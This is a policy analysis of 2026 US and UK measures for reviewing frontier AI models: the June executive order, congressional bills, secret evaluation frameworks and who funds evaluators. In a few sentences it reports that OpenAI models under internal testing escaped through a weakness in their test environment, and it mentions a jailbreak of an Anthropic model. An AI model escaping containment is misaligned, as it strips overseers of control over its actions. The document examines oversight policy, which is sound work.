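President Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a system for reviewing new models, in consultation with other officials. The system works in five steps:

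1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process that measures models' hacking ability, and they set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing crosses the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
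4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property apply.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Under the text, the 30 days come before a model's release to the partners, who may have it for some time before the public does. Several news reports instead described them as the 30 days before public release. A developer planning to give its partners a model on 1 March and release it to the public on 1 April could give the government access from 30 January, two months before the public launch.

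The threshold concerns hacking alone, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was only average at breaking into computers would not count as a covered frontier model. The order also depends on money that agencies already have. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers may decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that a government store of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

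A separate part of the order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators within 30 days. Its members would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. This clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software, unlike the one the Frontier Security Institute proposed for findings about the models.

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. Another Just Security article argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statutory basis, and the order did not invoke any. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* nevertheless describes the review as voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two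 models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI limited a release at the government's request.

The Commerce Department's power to stop a release came from export law, which the order doesn't mention. A developer that declines a review therefore breaks no rule in the order, but it knows that officials could still use export law to stop the release. That gives it a strong reason to cooperate.

CSIS expected the executive order to change little in practice. The CSIS paper *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that most major developers already gave CAISI early access, so the order mainly extends that practice to more agencies. However, the NSA now makes the key decision about which models count as dangerous enough for review, whereas CAISI, a civilian standards body, ran the earlier tests.

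### From Mythos to the August framework

Anthropic published its description of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, to use in repairing their own systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives to discuss how the model might affect their industry. Officials then considered much stronger measures than they eventually took. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested a licensing system modelled on the approval of new medicines.

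IAPS published *After Mythos*, its playbook of ten recommendations, while the White House was still weighing its options. By May officials had drafted an order that asked developers for up to 90 days' access. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives but dropped it a few hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had spoken to him since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Semafor reports that OpenAI supported the draft, so the industry was divided.

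Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the executive order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* adds that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration it could not put off an order forever, because their models would only become more powerful. Trump accepted a compromise on 1 June and signed the order the next day.

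The text had changed very little. The government's access period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The other main change placed the Commerce secretary between the White House and the standards institute that houses CAISI. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because it would not delay new models. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument, since Trump had signed practically the same document.

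On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the review framework on time, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. People who attended briefings described some of the contents for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During a review, the models stay in high-security storage, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed records of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review and encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to the finished product.

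The framework leaves out open models. This matters less than it might seem, because the leading American models are closed and the Chinese companies behind many of the best open-weight models would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review. But if an American developer planned to release the weights of a frontier model, the framework would not give the government early access to it.

The US government has continued to change these arrangements. On 29 September the White House announced another order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry, which the vice president presented as an alternative to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked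 to report informally to a White House office. This gives the center's findings a more direct route to the people in charge, but puts its independence at some risk.

### Whether the centres' advice caused the order

A centre's advice can only have caused a decision if it reached the people making it before they made up their minds. That timing alone is weak evidence, because dozens of organisations offer advice whenever a subject becomes urgent. The evidence is stronger if an unusual number, phrase or arrangement appears in the advice and then in the decision. It is strongest if a document or participant credits the centre and there is some reason to think officials would otherwise have acted differently.

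The IAPS playbook at most partly meets the first condition. IAPS published it in time, but there is no public record that Bessent, Wiles or Cairncross read it. Readers can compare its contents with what the administration did.

| IAPS's advice | The administration's action | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the federal hub for information on AI risks | Gave the Treasury a clearinghouse for software flaws | Poor |
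| Ask Congress to establish CAISI in law, with at least $84 million a year | Made no such request in the order and provided no new money | None |
| Have CAISI test models that companies use internally | Encouraged companies to share models close to release | Opposite |
| Have CAISI test for loss of control and automated AI research | Based the review threshold on hacking | None |
| Expand the use of AI to defend government networks | Told agencies to expand AI-enabled defensive tools | Good, but general |
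| Have the NSA's AI Security Center help protect developers and data centres | Gave that centre such a role in a memorandum of 5 June | Close |

The last row is the best evidence of influence. The memorandum, NSPM-11, names the same NSA centre as IAPS did and gives it a similar task. But the centre already worked with industry, so officials could easily have chosen it without prompting.

Other explanations account for most of the order. *Trump signs order designed to give government early look* (Duncan and Zakrzewski, 2026) attributes the scramble in Washington to Anthropic's announcement. CSIS connects the Treasury's leading role with Bessent's work with banks and developers. Both accounts, like WIRED's, credit officials and companies with the decisions and name no research centre. The centres' influence on the order is therefore unproven, though they may have helped in ways that leave no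 public trace, such as a private briefing or an idea that a former colleague took into government.

The path is easier to follow for one of the bills in Congress. In 2025 the Law Reform Institute proposed protecting AI companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security. It then advised the offices of the legislators who introduced a bill on the subject in July 2026. The bill has not yet become law. The people who wrote the proposal disclosed this advice in a Just Security article. They are an interested party, but their account identifies who gave advice, to whom and on what.

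The most significant advice that the administration did not take concerned internal models. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its own models, a stage that a review just before release would miss. Just Security therefore suggested that companies might reasonably want the government to evaluate models earlier. Earlier access might not have prevented the break-in, because the models escaped through a weakness in OpenAI's test environment and CAISI's evaluators might have concentrated on the models. But it would have given officials some warning of what those models could do.

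Testing finished models has practical advantages. Developers change a model repeatedly before release, so early test results can go out of date, and CAISI has few people to repeat the tests. A government with more evaluators would find IAPS's advice easier to follow.

### Britain's measures of October 2026

Britain's evaluators already work inside the government, so their findings reach it more directly. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced measures under which AISI is evaluating the latest generation of models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Such incidents could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

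The government also decided to expand its use of frontier AI in its own cyber defences, after two pilots helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. This is the most concrete of the measures, because officials already had results from the pilots.

The legal measures are at an earlier stage. Ministers will explore changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to cover loss of control over AI systems. They will also look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Near-miss reports could help investigators learn about dangers before anyone is hurt. None of this yet obliges developers to do anything. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, urged companies to "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks.

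A day later Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within the agency. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. It is MI5's third centre of this kind, after those for terrorism and state threats. McCallum wants it to "separate the bluster from the realities" and to give ministers one agreed assessment instead of competing views from different departments.

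The MI5 centre, like the one Hersman proposed for the United States, combines technical knowledge with secret intelligence. Its known members all come from the state, whereas Hersman wants companies involved. An agreed assessment can conceal honest disagreement. This could matter for biological weapons, McCallum's greatest worry, because specialists disagree about how much AI helps people who lack laboratory skills and materials.

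British evaluators still depend on American decisions, because the leading developers are American. In May a person in the technology industry told Axios it was unclear whether a company that gave the US government early access to a model could also share it with allied governments to test. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that this was still unresolved in October. The Cabinet Office said AISI's latest evaluations followed work with developers and the US government, so the two governments seem to have reached an arrangement for at least those models.

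### Where the bills in Congress stand

American legislators have proposed rules that would be harder for a later president to reverse than an executive order. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. A fourth bill deals with antitrust.

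| Proposal | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Put frontier AI under civilian federal oversight, without binding federal safety standards | Introduced with support from both parties, then revised |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms | Discussion draft |
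| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Protect companies that share information or jointly delay models because of listed security risks | Introduced on 23 July by members of both parties |

After the White House withheld its framework, Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that AI should be under civilian oversight (Fortune, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would come closest to what IAPS asked for, because evaluators working inside the companies could see models long before release.

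The antitrust bill covers six kinds of risk, including distillation by China and three other named countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a serious loss of human ability to oversee or shut down an AI system. A company that relied on the bill in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address such a risk. Companies planning a joint delay would have to notify the Justice Department first, and a court could still stop them. These conditions largely address ProMarket's worry about cartels, though a small competitor might not learn of an abuse until the damage was done.

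Any of the four bills that Congress does not pass before the new members take office in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats made large gains in the November elections, and the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight and enforcement in the coming year (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). It advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Hearings would be a new route for findings to reach government, since committees can demand documents that companies do not offer voluntarily.

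### What companies changed

A research centre's influence is easiest to see in companies' safety frameworks. RAND published its five security levels in 2024, and Google and Anthropic have since used them by name to describe how well they protect, or ought to protect, their models. RAND's effect on the defences themselves is much less certain, because Google's claim was vague and Anthropic did not commit to the level it recommended.

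Anthropic's release of Fable 5 shows how findings can change a model's safeguards before release. In April, the company judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general use, and in June it released Fable 5, a form of Mythos with added safeguards, to the public. The finding came mainly from Anthropic's own tests, so it needed no go-between. Officials and the company then disagreed about whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic called the jailbreak behind the June order narrow, while the government considered it serious enough to justify removing the model. They might have settled this before the launch if they had agreed on a test.

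Findings from one company can also improve another's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum used what its members shared to write guidance on biology and hacking requests that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It also built sets of test questions. The Forum believes this has made members' models safer, but it has not named a model that a company changed as a result.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best example of the government causing a company to release models in stages. OpenAI showed officials what the models could do and then, on 26 June, released them only to a small group of partners it had named to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open access to everyone. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the decision as a response to government pressure. The administration had approved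 a broad launch by 8 July, so its request delayed OpenAI by about 12 days.

Officials got what they wanted from OpenAI before the government had finished its framework for reviews. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's treatment two weeks earlier. This is plausible, but OpenAI may also have needed less persuading than its rivals, because it had supported the draft order in May, when the order would have given the government more time for reviews.

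Staged access can also delay distillation, but only if competitors restrict comparable models at the same time. Without legislation like the July bill, the companies' lawyers are unlikely to let them coordinate these restrictions.

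## Secrecy and independence: who can check the findings

Much of the evidence in this field comes from companies that test their own products, agencies that keep their results secret, or researchers who depend on a few donors. How far a reader should rely on it depends on who produced it and whether anyone else can check it.

### Independence and checkability

An independent evaluator is free from pressure by its funders, the companies whose models it tests and the state. A finding is checkable if an outsider can test it, for instance by repeating the experiment. An organisation can be independent without its findings being checkable, and vice versa.

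In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), in which its researchers used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a method of signing digital messages so that nobody can forge them. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that such an attack is very easy to verify. If the researchers hand over their code, anyone can see whether it recovers the secret keys, so Anthropic's obvious commercial interest in the result hardly matters.

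Anthropic's other July result was a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It was harder to check because nobody can confirm a subtle speed-up just by running a program. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to check that the theorem means what it appears to mean.

METR and Redwood Research's examination of what had gone wrong at OpenAI is an example of the opposite case. Neither organisation belongs to OpenAI, but a reader can't repeat their work without the access that OpenAI gave them. Their independence was also limited, because an evaluator that needs a company's permission to investigate has to keep some of that company's goodwill.

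### The halt at CAISI

In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI, the US government's civilian evaluator, to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The pause was to last while agencies carried out the new executive order. CAISI could continue testing and share its results within government.

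Senator Ted Budd objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's part in testing but asked the two officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

His letter had no visible effect. According to ABC News, CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, three months after members of Congress began asking why. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. At least one result did appear after the instruction, from the July test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Officials may object less to publishing weaknesses in foreign models, though one case can't establish that.

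CAISI is in a weak position to resist such instructions. It receives only $10 million a year. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now its acting director. Critics of its informal reporting line to the White House fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring the center more money and attention.

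### The lawsuit over the framework

The White House has also withheld its August framework for reviewing AI models. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported at the time that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

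By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out its case. Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September to learn what the framework contains, which companies take part and what its legal basis is. It argues that officials are choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may use them, without any oversight from Congress.

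Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that the government first sent Protect Democracy 132 pages. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October officials refused to release any of the 30 matching records, even though the two sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list that came with the refusal.

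| Records withheld | Pages | Date in 2026 | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation, legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, commercial confidence |

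The records remain secret, but the list shows that officials were approving partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and a day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group. The government also offered the draft order as its record of the framework's legal basis. A truly voluntary arrangement may need little legal basis, but the legal basis matters if companies believe they can't refuse.

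The national security exemption applies to information that officials have properly classified. Constantin reported that the framework was unclassified in August, so for the exemption to apply, either someone classified it later or the report was wrong. A judge could read the seven pages in private and decide whether the exemption applies. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, had found no ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November.

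### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Publishing some results would help attackers, who might learn from a detailed report which model to use, what to ask it and how to get round its safeguards. An intelligence agency that published a comparison of a model's methods with those of a hostile state would also reveal how much it knew about that state. Companies may share more if they trust the government to keep their secrets, and the records in the lawsuit include information from confidential customer lists. Secrecy also protects the tests themselves, because developers could train their next model on published questions and get a score that means very little.

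Secrecy also hides errors. A set-up error in AISI's Zero Energy test gave the models more internal access than intended, and readers can allow for this only because they know about it. If a similar error in a classified test caused a model to cross the threshold, the developer might never find out why the government had asked it to wait. An error that wrongly kept a model below the threshold could leave hospitals and power companies unprepared. The tested company's rivals also can't fix a weakness they share with it if nobody tells them about it.

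A report can give a model's score without including the working attack that produced it. AISI has done this throughout 2026, publishing success rates, costs and limitations for some of the most capable American models. Its example is a good reason to doubt that CAISI needed to stop publishing altogether, though it does not settle what to do when the finding itself is dangerous.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

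Cryptography keeps bank payments and private messages secret with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In 2026 AI models began to find better ways to attack some of those problems. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could also solve some of them, so governments have been moving to "post-quantum" methods designed to resist attacks from one.

On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum methods. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers examined the attack and judged it impractical. Two days later the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum methods because of other discoveries that AI companies had reported privately. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

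Many people thought these were parts of the same discovery. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes rumours that the main encryption methods had failed and that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. An American official told people they did not need to hoard food.

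Anthropic and OpenAI tried to ease concerns with a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that these weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new American post-quantum standards. They had told the government promptly and restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

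Outsiders therefore can't tell which methods are weak, how weak they are or how much computing power an attack would take. Two companies reached similar findings separately, which makes a simple mistake less likely, but both have an interest in showing that their models are powerful and their conduct responsible. Eight technology companies, including these two, endorsed the NSA's call, but a company can sensibly support better encryption without having checked the discovery.

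Accounts of the government's role are just as hard to check. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials about their progress since the summer. It also reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that the administration had asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency disputed reports of such a request on 8 December.

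The case for secrecy is unusually strong when the flaw is in the mathematics of an encryption method. A company can repair faulty software with an update, but everyone who uses a flawed method must replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, and some organisations will take longer. Publishing the flaw could do harm even after that, because a spy agency may have stored years of encrypted messages, hoping to read them later.

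Most users also don't need the details, since the advice is to adopt the new methods regardless. The details would help an organisation that has a thousand systems to replace and doesn't know which to replace first.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT and co-founder of the cryptography company Duality Technologies, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her to support their position that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is a persuasive argument for continuing the research but a much weaker one for publishing every method at once.

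Goldwasser also helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. In principle, a company could use one to show that it had a valid attack while keeping the attack secret. If the attack were fast enough to run, outsiders could instead set a fresh puzzle that only a working attack could solve. Either method would give the public some evidence, at little extra risk now that everyone knows the weaknesses exist. But a proof might take a long time to prepare, and a theoretical attack might need too much computing power to demonstrate.

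Restrictions on research could make future findings harder to check. Grubbs (2026) reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that Anthropic has barred all customers, including those it has vetted for security work, from using Claude to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters might block legitimate mathematics but expected them to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus model. Cryptographers are rare, but they could account for many of the affected sessions.

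Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but he fears that broad restrictions would give the NSA the control over independent cryptography it has sought for half a century, while large companies negotiate exemptions. The scope of the new rules was still unclear when he wrote, and they could hurt his own work. But his worry fits the events of that week. Outside cryptographers corrected the public's impression of the November attack because they could study it, and in future they may need the same models to do so.

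### Letting some outsiders in

People outside a company or agency could still check its secret work if their access were controlled. RUSI proposes tiers of secure access, in which outsiders can see more as the conditions become stricter. For example, a university team might query a model through a monitored connection, while a few vetted specialists might work in a guarded room on a version of the model without safeguards. More people could then catch mistakes without all of them receiving dangerous material. But whoever controls admission can exclude critics, so published rules and a right of appeal would help.

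A second possibility is to give the work to assessors with security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June executive order the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research and development centres assess models before the agencies take the final decision. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are non-government laboratories that work under long-term contracts for federal agencies.

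These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. They don't depend on money from AI developers, but they are much less independent of the state. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors under this plan. The arrangement should catch technical mistakes but would give less protection if senior officials wanted a particular answer.

VandeHei's reporting makes the objection more pressing. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime, but also thought it looked like smart, proactive work. He considers the NSA the only federal agency with enough skilled people to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. That expertise supports letting the NSA run tests, but doesn't justify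 making it the only judge of them.

The last option is to publish the criteria and keep the details secret. A government could announce that it will review any model that breaks into a well-defended company network in more than half its attempts, without revealing how it built the test network. Developers could then predict the decision, and legislators could debate whether half was the right threshold. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish what qualifies an organisation as a "trusted partner" that receives models early. This would reveal very little, because the criteria need not name any partner, and it would make favouritism easier to spot.

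### Who pays

An evaluator's use of secret criteria is one reason to ask whom it answers to, and its funding is another. Evaluators often share the same few funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

A $55 million grant to Georgetown's centre in 2019 covered five years, which gave the centre some protection because it did not have to please its donor every year to keep its staff. But a centre that owes its existence to one donor will know that donor's priorities when the grant runs out and it needs new funding.

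Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND also does a lot of work for the US government, so it could survive the loss of any single donor. Its stated policy bars donors from influencing findings or recommendations, and it sends reports to reviewers outside the project. These safeguards help protect a report's conclusions, but they apply only after someone has chosen the subject.

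Open Philanthropy also gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022 and $4 million in 2023. Those grants predate the Frontier Security Institute, which the center founded in 2026, so they don't show who pays for the institute now. The institute planned to develop tests for national security users with Scale AI. Meta, which makes frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in 2025, so a test that Scale AI helps design could be used to compare Meta's models with its competitors'. The institute could address this possible conflict of interest by publishing the test's design or leaving out Meta's models.

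The Frontier Model Forum is openly an industry body, funded by its member companies. In 2023 it announced a research fund of more than $10 million, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum appointed an outside organisation to run the fund, with independent experts among its advisers.

Staff also have ties to AI companies and government. RAND and AISI have employed people from the leading AI companies, who know how developers work and may hope to return. The Frontier Security Institute has mostly hired former officials, so it has closer ties to the agencies it wants to advise than to the companies. These ties are hard to avoid because few people outside government and the AI companies have the necessary experience.

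### The argument over one network

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a programme run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Many of those involved had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives high priority to the risk of AI catastrophe. Critics said the network was drawing policymakers' attention away from present harms such as bias and towards licensing rules that would suit the biggest developers.

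Horizon replied that its funder did not choose the fellows or decide where they worked. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, and that the order's reporting rules for large models resembled RAND's recommendations. RAND answered that bringing research to policymakers was its job. One of its researchers had told colleagues that government departments were already worried about catastrophic risks and had asked RAND for analysis.

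The evidence of influence is much better here than for the 2026 order, because participants acknowledged RAND's role. It does not show that the donor dictated the advice. The influence was also fragile, since President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

In 2026 critics made a different complaint, that the movement had become too close to the AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Schmidt also invested. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Some funders of research into the dangers of AI therefore also had money or family in one of the companies under study.

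Moskovitz has said that he moved his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, which would remove his personal gain but not his interest in the company's success. Another reply, which holds for technical staff, is that researchers need access to the companies and people who have worked there. A donor, though, can pay for a good study of a developer without owning shares in it.

The two complaints partly conflict. The first implies that the network exaggerates the danger of AI, and the second that it is too easy on AI developers. Both could be true if the network favours rules that a careful large developer can meet but its smaller rivals can't. Testing this would mean comparing what the funded groups recommended with what Anthropic wanted. They differ on at least one subject, since people who worked on RAND's security levels have called for SL5 facilities, while Anthropic has declined to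 commit even to SL4 alone.

### Influence on answers and on questions

There is little evidence that donors have changed findings. RAND's January 2024 biological study found that language models had made no significant difference to attack plans, a result unhelpful to anyone raising money to prevent AI-assisted epidemics. Open Philanthropy has given large grants to both RAND and the Center for AI Safety, yet RAND researchers have been among the sharpest critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which the center's director helped to devise. That disagreement makes it unlikely that the donor controlled their conclusions.

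The biology trial that the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund is harder to judge because its main result suited the sponsors, although the researchers had registered their main measure in advance. Unpublished work is even harder to judge, because if a funder persuaded a centre to drop an unwelcome study, outsiders would have no published results to check.

Influence over which questions researchers ask is much better documented, and it is mostly open. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund a think tank on technology and security, and Georgetown built one. Governments also shape research when they set an institute's mandate, as Britain did when it dropped bias from AISI's work. Funding one subject over others is not misconduct, and a subject can deserve study regardless of who pays for it.

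The effect on policy can still be large. Officials can get advice on stolen model weights or engineered viruses from several well-staffed centres, but those centres offer far less help on how often a model wrongly accuses benefit claimants of fraud, even if each one reports its findings honestly. External reviewers can't correct this gap because they see only studies that someone has paid for.
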